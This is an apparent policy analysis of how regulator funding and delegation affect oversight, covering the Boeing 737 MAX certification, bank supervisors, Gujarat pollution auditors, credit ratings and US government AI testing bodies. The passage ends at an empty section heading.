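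### Why the FAA hands work to manufacturers

Boeing needs a type certificate for each aircraft design and an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft it builds. Congress allows the FAA to delegate work on both. The agency has done so for more than 50 years, and most other countries' aviation regulators delegate too.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives the usual reasons for delegating certification work to a manufacturer's employees. The FAA has few engineers, and the manufacturer's staff know its products better than anyone else. The FAA has delegated more as aircraft have become more complex. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

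### How the Organization Designation Authorization works

The FAA created the current system, the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), in 2005 and had it fully running by 2009. Under the ODA, the FAA authorises a company to set up a unit of its own employees to act for the agency. During the certification of the 737 MAX, Boeing had about 1,500 of these employees, then known as authorised representatives. Boeing paid them and largely chose them, and a Boeing vice president ran the unit. The FAA previously had much more say over individual appointments.

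When a company applies to certify a new aircraft, the FAA first settles which safety rules apply. The company writes plans explaining how it will show that each system meets them. The FAA then decides which plans and findings to keep for its own engineers and which to hand to the company's unit. It is supposed to delegate familiar, low-risk work and keep anything novel or critical to safety.

The company's engineers then run the tests and analyses. For delegated work, an authorised representative decides on the FAA's behalf whether the results satisfy the rule. The FAA audits the unit, checks some of its work according to risk and issues the type certificate. It remains responsible for the safety of the design, whoever made the findings.

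The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's contractors work for the regulator, whereas Boeing pays the salaries of the representatives who judge its work. FAA rules require the company to protect representatives from undue pressure, but under Boeing's procedures, a representative with a problem was supposed to try to solve it inside the unit before involving FAA experts.

### What the FAA did not know about MCAS

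The 737 MAX is a version of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS could move the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle at which it met the air, but MCAS acted on the reading from only one.

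In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading on a Lion Air flight caused MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. Less than five months later, MCAS acted on another false reading on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed and killed 157 people.

In 2013 the FAA had delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the aircraft, Boeing had 79 of 91 tasks. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, found that the safety documents covering MCAS were among the items the FAA first kept and later delegated.

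Boeing originally designed MCAS for sharp turns at high speed. In March 2016, two senior Boeing managers approved a version with more power to move the stabiliser at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who granted it did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. Congressional investigators could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

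Some of Boeing's authorised representatives were aware of problems that the FAA did not know about. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result catastrophic. FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Four representatives knew of this result, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring a "greater certification and training impact". A representative agreed. In 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, but did not tell the FAA. Not all of these omissions broke FAA rules.

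Boeing sent its hazard analysis to the FAA too late to influence the design, and only as a summary. The detailed assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal papers.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review also questioned how Boeing had calculated the risk. Boeing classed one type of MCAS failure as hazardous, so its probability could be no more than one in 10 million. To meet that limit, Boeing multiplied the chance that the system would fail by a one-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in a particular range of flight conditions:

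1/10,000 (system failure) × 1/1,000 (flight conditions) = 1/10,000,000

Under this method, a system could fail a thousand times as often as the limit and still pass. The experts believed the one-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests, not for this calculation. A reviewer would need to know the guidance well to spot the problem.

The FAA was meant to review novel features itself, but it relied on Boeing to point them out. Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as novel, partly because a military tanker already had a version of it. The international experts thought the differences from the tanker's version were important enough that Boeing should have clearly pointed MCAS out to the FAA.

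### Too few specialists, and pressure on the ones there were

The FAA office overseeing Boeing had 45 staff. Only 24 were engineers, about one for every 62 representatives, and only six of the engineers were senior. The office assigned two technical staff to each Boeing airliner programme, and some of them were new to the work. The FAA as a whole had very few certification staff who specialised in how pilots interact with machines.

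The international experts concluded that this shortage may have left too few FAA specialists working on the MAX. They believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. They thought the amount of delegation could be safe with enough FAA oversight. The Democratic staff who wrote the House committee's report called the delegation excessive.

Many FAA employees agreed with the committee. In a survey the agency received in February 2020, 54 percent of respondents in its certification service said it did not delegate appropriately. Three unions representing FAA staff had warned in February 2017 that audits after certification were unlikely to find unsafe features. Unions have an interest in keeping work inside the agency, but the FAA certified the MAX a month later without understanding MCAS.

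Boeing's representatives also faced pressure. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39 percent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey didn't measure how often pressure changed a finding. FAA managers sometimes overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour, for example on protecting the 787 from lightning. Staff investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee, then chaired by a Republican, concluded that even after the crashes, Boeing inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

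In February 2021, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. Yet the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, so stricter compliance with the process would not have been enough.

The House committee called the FAA's failure regulatory capture. The evidence comes closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test than the evidence on the nuclear or drug regulators does, because Boeing staff deliberately played down MCAS to avoid scrutiny and cost. The managers' decisions to overrule their experts suggest a wider pattern, though the committee investigated only Boeing's ODA. But the FAA engineers who missed the flaw in MCAS were mostly uninformed rather than lenient, and engineers with more independence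 but the same information might have missed it too.

### The 2020 reform and its results

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each person a company appoints to its unit. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including the operation and possible failures of any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew. The FAA may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how people will respond. The Act also makes it illegal for a company's supervisors to interfere with its representatives, and protects the representatives' right to talk to the FAA.

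These rules address the secrecy around MCAS quite directly, but the FAA still needs people who can use the information. In 2021, the DOT Office of Inspector General doubted that the agency's oversight could identify future high-risk problems at Boeing's unit. The FAA accepted all 14 of its recommendations. Bloomberg News' *Watchdog Calls FAA Oversight Still Inadequate After Reforms* reported that the auditors also found the agency was still short of engineering resources.

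Boeing still pays its representatives. In February 2024 an expert panel required by the Act reported that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that some remained, particularly through decisions about pay and furloughs.

The FAA took a more direct role in certifying the MAX-7, a smaller version of the aircraft. It approved the design on 3 August 2026, after almost a decade of review. The FAA (2026) says it performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors, and required design changes where necessary. The first MAX had taken less than five years from application to certificate. The crashes and other technical problems also delayed the MAX-7, so the difference does not measure only the time added by closer review.

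### Who signs for each aircraft

Boeing kept its ODA after the crashes, but the FAA took over issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, the latter because of production faults (AviationPros, *Boeing Gets Limited Delegation for 737 MAX and 787 Airworthiness Certificates*). In May 2025 the agency renewed the ODA for three years. In September 2025 the FAA (2025) announced a limited return of authority to Boeing, and from 29 September the two issued certificates in alternating weeks.

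On 17 July 2026 the FAA (2026) announced that Boeing could again issue airworthiness certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, starting three days later. The agency said that Boeing's staff and government inspectors had been reaching similar findings (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*).

The alternating weeks let the FAA compare Boeing's employees unusually directly with public officials doing the same job. The similar results suggest that Boeing's staff were not passing bad aircraft during the comparison, but they may become less careful now that it has ended. The results also provide little evidence about whether Boeing can judge its own designs, because an aircraft built exactly to a flawed design would pass the final check.

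Government inspectors can miss production faults too. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Boeing had delivered the aircraft about two months earlier, when the FAA was still issuing every MAX certificate. The bolts that should have held the panel were missing, and the cabin lining hid their absence. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford argues that inspectors who no longer do final checks can look for defects earlier in production, where they would have had a better chance of noticing the missing bolts.

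That depends on how well the FAA oversees the factories. A later inspector general's audit also found weaknesses in this oversight, according to *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA's Boeing Oversight Failures*, from the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth. Inspectors also have more aircraft to cover, because the FAA has raised its monthly limit on MAX production from 38 to 47 over the past year.

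### How many engineers the regulator needs

Defenders of delegation point to aviation's safety record. American airlines flew more than 10 million flights a year from 2010 to 2018, and only one passenger died in an accident. But most airliners in service then had designs that the FAA certified before the ODA existed. The FAA was already delegating work when it certified them, so the record supports delegation in general more than it supports letting companies choose who acts for the regulator. Boeing developed the 787 and the 737 MAX under the ODA, and regulators grounded both, although the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure accepts that the system did not cause all of their problems.

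Replacing Boeing's 1,500 representatives with government engineers would cost about $750 million a year, at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's average of $497,000 per full-time employee. That is more than three-quarters of the commission's budget, and it would cover the oversight of only one manufacturer. The figure is probably an overestimate, because some representatives may not work full-time on certification. But the FAA would still have to find the engineers, and many of the people with the right experience already work for Boeing.

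A small FAA team that understood flight controls and pilot behaviour might have caught the flaw in MCAS if it had seen the redesign and the simulator result in time. The agency probably did not need anything like 1,500 more engineers to do this. A regulator needs that much expertise before it delegates, because someone has to recognise which parts of a design are new or dangerous enough for the regulator to review itself.

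The FAA depended on Boeing for knowledge, though not for licence fees. More tax money could have paid for specialists, but they would also have needed access to Boeing's internal papers, which recorded its assumptions about how pilots would respond.

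## Whether the payer sways the judge in banking, auditing and credit rating

Boeing chose and paid the engineers who judged its designs for the FAA, but it also knew far more about those designs than the agency did, so the 737 MAX case can't show how much the payments mattered. To measure that, researchers have to compare similar firms, or ideally the same firm, judged by people who are paid in different ways. Economists have found or created such comparisons among American banks, polluting factories in India and corporate bonds.

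### Washington Mutual and its supervisor

An American bank chooses its supervisor when it chooses its charter, the licence it operates under. Thrifts are savings banks that must keep most of their assets in mortgage lending. From 1989 to 2011 the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), part of the Treasury, supervised federally chartered thrifts and funded itself by charging them assessments. A thrift that became a national bank paid the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) instead. OTS therefore lost income when a thrift left its supervision and gained income when a bank came under it.

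The mortgage lender Countrywide switched regulators in 2007. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) cites the official inquiry into the financial crisis for Countrywide's reasons. The OCC had begun to look harder at its property appraisals, and the Federal Reserve disliked its "option" mortgages, which let borrowers choose how much to pay each month.

Washington Mutual, with more than $300 billion in assets, was the largest thrift under the Office of Thrift Supervision. The Treasury inspector general found that it supplied up to 15 percent of the agency's assessment income between 2003 and 2008. By comparison, each reactor's annual fee is less than 1 percent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget.

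*Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the 2011 report of a two-year investigation by the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) repeatedly identified significant problems in Washington Mutual's lending, appraisals, risk management and securities from 2004 to 2008. OTS asked for corrections, which the bank promised but didn't make. OTS took no enforcement action to make the bank comply until the bank was losing billions of dollars.

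The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insured Washington Mutual's deposits and would have to pay if the bank failed, also tried to examine it. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) resisted and at times impeded those examinations. Washington Mutual collapsed in September 2008, in the largest bank failure in American history. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the collapse would have used up the deposit insurance fund if JPMorgan Chase had not taken over the bank's assets.

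The examiners found the faults, so a lack of technical capacity can't explain this failure. In *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the Senate subcommittee blamed the examiners' superiors, who avoided formal enforcement and treated banks as "constituents". The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision* summarises the Senate report as describing regulatory capture.

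The fees gave OTS a plausible motive for leniency, but one case can't show that they caused it. Reluctance to use formal enforcement seems to have been part of the agency's culture. If OTS was just as gentle with thrifts that paid it very little, the size of Washington Mutual's payments would not explain how it treated that bank. OTS managers may also have feared that public action against such a large bank would start a run on deposits. But an agency can want to keep a large payer even if the payer never threatens to leave, so the files may contain little evidence of the fees' influence.

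Federal supervisors charge banks fees that rise with their assets, but the rate changes at set thresholds. In the working paper *Funding and Incentives of Regulators*, Kisin and Manela (2014) used these changes to try to separate the effect of the fee from the effect of size. They found that supervisors were more lenient towards banks that paid more. But those banks could still switch supervisors by changing their charter, so the result doesn't show how a supervisor would treat a firm that had to pay and could not leave.

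### Examiners who take turns at the same bank

Comparing banks under different supervisors is usually misleading, because a risky bank may seek out a lenient supervisor. Agarwal's team avoided this problem by studying a rule that temporarily removed the choice. Banks with a state charter answer to both a state banking department and a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve or the FDIC. After a 1994 law, state and federal examiners began to take turns, usually every 12 or 18 months, so the date of the visit determined who examined a bank, regardless of its health.

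Each examination ends in a rating from 1 (best) to 5, which covers the bank's capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and exposure to market risk. A worse rating can raise the bank's deposit insurance premiums and make a merger harder to get approved. Agarwal and colleagues compared the ratings that the two sets of examiners gave the same banks from 1996 to 2010. If both had applied the same standards, each would have made roughly half of the rating changes.

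| Changes in a bank's rating | By federal examiners | By state examiners |
|---|---|---|
| All downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades to 3, 4 or 5 | 69% | 31% |
| Upgrades | 45% | 55% |

The gap was widest in the rating for management, where examiners have the most discretion. Banks also held more capital and reported more bad loans and lower profits under federal examiners, but their lending grew no more slowly. Some began adjusting their accounts in the six months before a federal visit.

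State examiners' leniency probably did harm. A bank was more likely to get into serious trouble later if its federal examiners had rated it more harshly than its state examiners. A one-standard-deviation increase in the gap between the two ratings raised the likelihood by about 40 percent. The gap was also larger in states where more banks failed. This evidence is weaker than the study's comparison of ratings, because lenient examiners were not assigned to states at random.

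State banking departments charge the banks they supervise, mostly in proportion to the banks' assets, while the Federal Reserve and the FDIC charge nothing for examinations. If fees made state examiners lenient, they should have been most lenient with large banks, and they were. The gap between state and federal examiners was about 30 percent wider for a bank one standard deviation larger than average.

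But large banks also employ more people in the state, are harder to understand, and can more easily afford to move to another supervisor. Agarwal's team had no data on the fees that individual banks paid, so it could not separate any effect of fees from these other differences.

Other differences between the agencies seem to matter more. When a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, the gap between federal and state ratings widened by about 50 percent, which suggests that state officials were protecting local jobs and lending. State ratings were closer to federal ones where the state spent more of its budget on training and had more experienced staff. The study is therefore convincing evidence that the choice of examiner affects the rating, but much weaker evidence about the effect of the examiner's source of income.

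It also found no sign that examiners were lenient in the hope of a job in finance. States whose examiners more often moved into the industry were stricter, perhaps because firms hire the most skilled people.

Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage (2023), in *Regulatory Connections and Public Subsidies*, found that nearly one in three American banks had a director who had worked for or advised a bank regulator. These banks faced weaker discipline and shifted more of their risk onto taxpayers than banks without such directors. The economists attribute this to biased regulators, and think it less likely that the directors traded favours or taught banks how to evade the rules. Fees can't easily explain the difference, because it depends on who sits on the board.

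A supervisor can also do a poor job by monitoring less. Bisetti (2017), in *The Value of Regulators as Monitors*, found that when the Federal Reserve unexpectedly cut back its remote monitoring of some banks, those banks manipulated their reported earnings more. Their market value also fell by 7 percent relative to the book value of their equity. Shareholders apparently valued the monitoring, so regulated firms may not always want their regulator to do less.

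### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The strongest evidence comes from a randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit to its pollution control board. Most of these factories had to hire and pay a private firm to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in their waste water and chimney gases.

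The rules already contained safeguards. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for filing a false report. Yet taking and testing all the samples at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000 rupees, and factories reported paying only about 24,000 ($480) for an audit, so many auditors must have been skipping some of the work.

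Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test an alternative. They took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a modest profit.
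- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The experiment called these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees an audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of factories still under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of those factories exceeded the limit for particles in chimney gas, but the colleges found that 59 percent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings, compared with 19 percent of the colleges', fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

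Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this by about 80 percent, to around 5 percent. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firm reported more violations at factories under the new rules, so better auditors joining the experiment don't explain the change.

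About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules. The reduction was mostly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. The dirtiest factories accounted for nearly all of the improvement, so the share of readings within the limits hardly rose. This fits the board's habit of keeping its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for extreme violations.

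The estimate of the pollution effect is less secure than the one for false reports because it depends partly on a few very dirty factories under the old rules. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings are genuine.

### Why the experiment can't credit one reform

The new rules applied assignment, central payment, backchecks and higher pay together at every factory they covered, so comparing these factories with those under the old rules measures the combined effect. The experiment can't show how much false reporting would have fallen if the researchers had changed only who paid. Testing each part separately would have required more factories than the two regions had.

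The researchers also expected some of the parts to fail if used alone. Without backchecks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and invent the readings anyway, or take a side payment from the factory. With backchecks but no random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still help an auditor get hired again. An auditor whom nobody could dismiss would still have a reason to skip the sampling if the fee didn't cover its cost.

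The evidence on the separate parts of the new rules is weaker. When accuracy pay began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the group under the old rules. But the researchers introduced that pay for everyone under the new rules at the same time, so something else that changed at the start of the year could explain the rise. Auditors working under the old rules also reported more accurately after the colleges had recently checked one of their clients in that group. This tentatively suggests that checking works even when the factory still chooses and pays the auditor.

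The central fund was money raised for the study, not a charge on the factories. A compulsory levy paid into the same fund should give auditors much the same incentives, since no factory could withhold its share to punish a bad report. The experiment did not test this, and it was too short to show whether auditors and the people checking them would eventually collude. The team estimated the extra cost at about $1,300 per factory and, very tentatively, the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300.

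### When bond issuers began to pay for their ratings

A credit rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, and a better rating usually lets the borrower pay less interest. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) used to charge investors for their ratings of corporate bonds. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and S&P did the same in July 1974.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used the four years between the two switches. They compared the agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978:

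effect of the switch = (S&P − Moody's, after July 1974) − (S&P − Moody's, before July 1974)

Moody's charged issuers throughout, so its ratings serve as a benchmark for S&P's. A general change in companies' risk after 1974 should have moved both agencies' ratings and left the difference between them unchanged. Before S&P switched to charging issuers, it rated bonds lower than Moody's did. Afterwards, its ratings rose until the two agencies' ratings no longer differed.

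S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this cut bond interest rates by about 0.1 percentage points, saving a typical issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. Ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring S&P higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. A general loosening of S&P's standards would probably have raised ratings more widely.

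Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the same switches and reports that once issuers paid agencies, their ratings predicted default more accurately and promptly than before, relative to those of agencies that charged investors. Companies that received more favourable ratings also later earned higher profits. The paper attributes the improvement to paying clients sharing private information with their raters. On this view, S&P had been too pessimistic about some companies before 1974 because it knew less about them.

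Both effects could have happened at once, since an agency can learn more from a client and also give that client the benefit of the doubt. The evidence that charging issuers raised ratings is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made ratings misleading. A public regulator may not have to choose between independence and information, because the law can let it demand a firm's data without the firm being its client.

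Later evidence leans towards bias. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) found that companies that had been with an agency longer got better ratings than similar companies but defaulted just as often. If the better ratings had come from the agency knowing these companies well and rightly judging them safer, they should have defaulted less. The advantage was greatest for companies with more reason to manipulate what they told the agency or to press it for a higher rating. Investors seem to have noticed, since they paid less for these companies' bonds. Duflo and colleagues also cite a study by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings from an agency paid by issuers with those from one paid by investors. The gap was largest where the issuer-paid agency probably had the most business at stake.

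Charging investors instead of issuers doesn't remove the conflict of interest. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, a rating agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds that paid more interest. Financial rules make some investors hold extra capital against bonds with low ratings, so those who want high-interest bonds benefit from generous ratings, as issuers do.

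### A judge the payer can dismiss

Egan-Jones's upgrades are easier to explain if a judge tends to please whoever can stop paying it, whether or not that is the firm under review. Bond issuers can hire another rating agency, Gujarat's factories could hire another auditor, and thrifts could move to another supervisor, so the judge in each case had a financial reason to become known as lenient.

| Who judges | Does the judged firm pay? | Can the firm choose or drop its judge? |
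|---|---|---|
| Auditors in Gujarat, old rules | Yes | Yes |
| Auditors in Gujarat, new rules | No | No |
| Credit rating agencies since the 1970s | Mostly | Yes |
| Office of Thrift Supervision | Yes | Yes, by changing its charter |
| State bank examiners | Yes | Yes, by changing its charter |
| Inspectors of select-agent laboratories | No | Partly, where two offices share an agent |
| Food and Drug Administration | Yes | No |
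| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Yes | No |

When firms can neither withhold a fee nor apply to another agency, the agency does not need to please them to keep their money. The same applies to some private bodies, such as FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers and charges firms that generally have to belong to it.

None of the studies separates the effect of paying a regulator from the effect of choosing one. A direct test would change who pays a regulator that firms cannot leave. The Gujarat experiment changed who paid the auditors and who chose them at the same time, and S&P's clients could go elsewhere before and after 1974. The case for compulsory fees therefore rests on reasoning about incentives and on the lack of good evidence that such fees make a regulator lenient. That seems enough to reject the claim that any payment from industry corrupts a regulator, but not to treat compulsory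 fees as harmless.

A firm that has to pay its regulator can still seek influence through the legislature, or through negotiations like those over the FDA's review deadlines. An agency may also be reluctant to make a decision that would close a firm supplying a large share of its income. That danger would be greater for a regulator funded by a few AI developers than for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

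Firms can also regain a choice of who assesses them, even where the law seems to deny it. They may move abroad, press for a second agency with overlapping powers, or persuade lawmakers to let them hire a private assessor from an approved list. Gujarat had such a list, and its auditors could lose their certificates for lying.

Reputation may limit the damage where firms choose their own auditor or rater. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more. They also suggest that auditors have better incentives in a market with a few large audit firms that have valuable reputations to protect, but they add that in the United States, reports have not been reliable without oversight even in very concentrated markets.

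Random assignment would be harder to use for complicated products than for factory waste. An auditor needs about a day to sample a factory's emissions, but may need months to learn a large company's accounts, and that knowledge would go unused if the regulator assigned someone new every year. Duflo's team suggests longer assignments in such cases. Fewer auditors would then have to start from scratch, but each would have more time to grow close to the firm, and Mählmann's results suggest that long relationships can make a judge more generous.

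## Government AI testing bodies funded by taxpayers

Taxpayers fund the main government bodies that test frontier AI models. Developers pay nothing for the tests, so they can't respond to a bad result by withholding a fee. In the United States and Britain, however, they can decline to hand over their next model. The American body had only about $15 million in fiscal year 2026, a little over half of what the select-agent inspectors had ten years earlier.

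### One centre under three names

The US government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. In June 2025, NIST (2025) announced Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's plan to turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which would be industry's main contact in government for testing AI systems. The new mandate put more weight on national security and foreign AI.

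By the end of September 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes an executive order that tells the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which is probably the reason for the new name.

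The centre has six teams, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. One tests whether models can find and exploit software flaws, and another measures their abilities in chemistry and biology. A third studies how attackers hijack AI agents. The Frontier Assessment team tests general abilities, often with the developer before release, and compares American models with foreign ones. A fifth team studies AI in everyday use, and the sixth manages agreements with developers. At the end of September, no team was hiring.

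IFP, a Washington think tank, got the $15 million by adding a $10 million appropriation to half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund. The loan covered fiscal years 2025 and 2026, so it has now run out. The centre's allocation is $10 million a year, according to a November 2026 Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The president asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal year 2027. Officials prepared that request before Anthropic released Mythos Preview, the model whose hacking ability alarmed the government in April.

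The budget allows a rough estimate of headcount. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. It adds 10 percent for other overheads, then 10 percent of the new total for contractors and 8 percent for computing:

$15 million ÷ ($350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18) ≈ 33 people

If the centre spent nothing on those extras, it could afford 43 staff. On $10 million a year, the same formula gives 22. The true number could be higher, because some staff earn less than the formula assumes and other agencies may lend people.

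The $350,000 is based on a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. NIST can pay some senior researchers more under special rules. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) argues that the faster hiring powers proposed for the centre would not close the pay gap with industry. Staff must also be US citizens.

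Despite this, Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the centre's technical talent as among the strongest in Washington. The centre's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. Low pay and a small budget seem to have limited the number of its experts more than their quality.

### Directors, publications and the White House

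In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards that company. Khan argues that a credible evaluator has to hire people from frontier developers because hardly anyone else has the expertise. Khan adds that it should manage the conflict of interest with recusal rules and cooling-off periods. Those rules would not have kept Burns in the job if the objection to him was political.

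Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Fall's appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to name a new director within weeks. In November the centre still had no permanent head, and Arvind Raman, the director of its parent institute, NIST, was running both.

In June, the administration stopped NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. A month earlier, the Commerce Department had removed details of three testing agreements from its website without explanation. Members of Congress began asking about the missing reports in August. The halt may not cover everything, because CAISSI lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. Either CAISSI published that assessment just before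 the halt, or the halt exempts some foreign models.

Publication matters more for this centre than for a licensing agency because the centre can't refuse a release, and a public finding is one of the few ways it can put pressure on a developer. Outsiders also need published reports to check its methods.

In November, two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Officially, the centre answers to NIST's director, and outsiders would be able to check little about an informal arrangement. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre influence and money. ABC News reported that the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

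### Access up to 30 days before release

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs several agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

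Developers may volunteer to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure. If the public release comes later, the government could have access for more than 30 days before the public does. NIST, the testing centre's parent, has only a consulting role.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order relies on existing appropriations rather than new funding. It also warns that developers might decline to take part or that the review might be too short to find some risks.

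Forlini (2026) reported in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials took a draft of the detailed framework to developers on 4 August but had no plans to publish it. In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that, as a compromise, the government keep the tests classified but publish a threshold for computing power or capability, so that developers know whether they face review.

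The NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the agency is in a position to catch its errors. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres check the agency's work, since they don't take money from the developers. An extra review would take time, so the centres would probably be most useful checking the tests before a model arrives.

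### Why commentators call it licensing

The order says it creates no mandatory licence. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly.

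The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, and that the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. The Center is on the left, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, also called the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

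The comparison seems fair, because the government withdrew one developer's models and attached a condition to another's. But a firm applying for an ordinary licence can usually read the standard it must meet, and can challenge a refusal. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* describes the order as part of a style of government based on broad executive discretion. It is also unclear what would happen to a developer that refused a request, since OpenAI agreed to the one it received.

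The testing centre had little influence on the June decisions. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the withdrawal, and Fall was familiar with the results, but Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Johnson, in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*, gives the centre a larger role, describing it as one of the White House's key ways of judging which models are a step change in capability. Both accounts could be true if the centre supplies technical findings and other officials decide how to act on them.

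### What an evaluator has to do in 30 days

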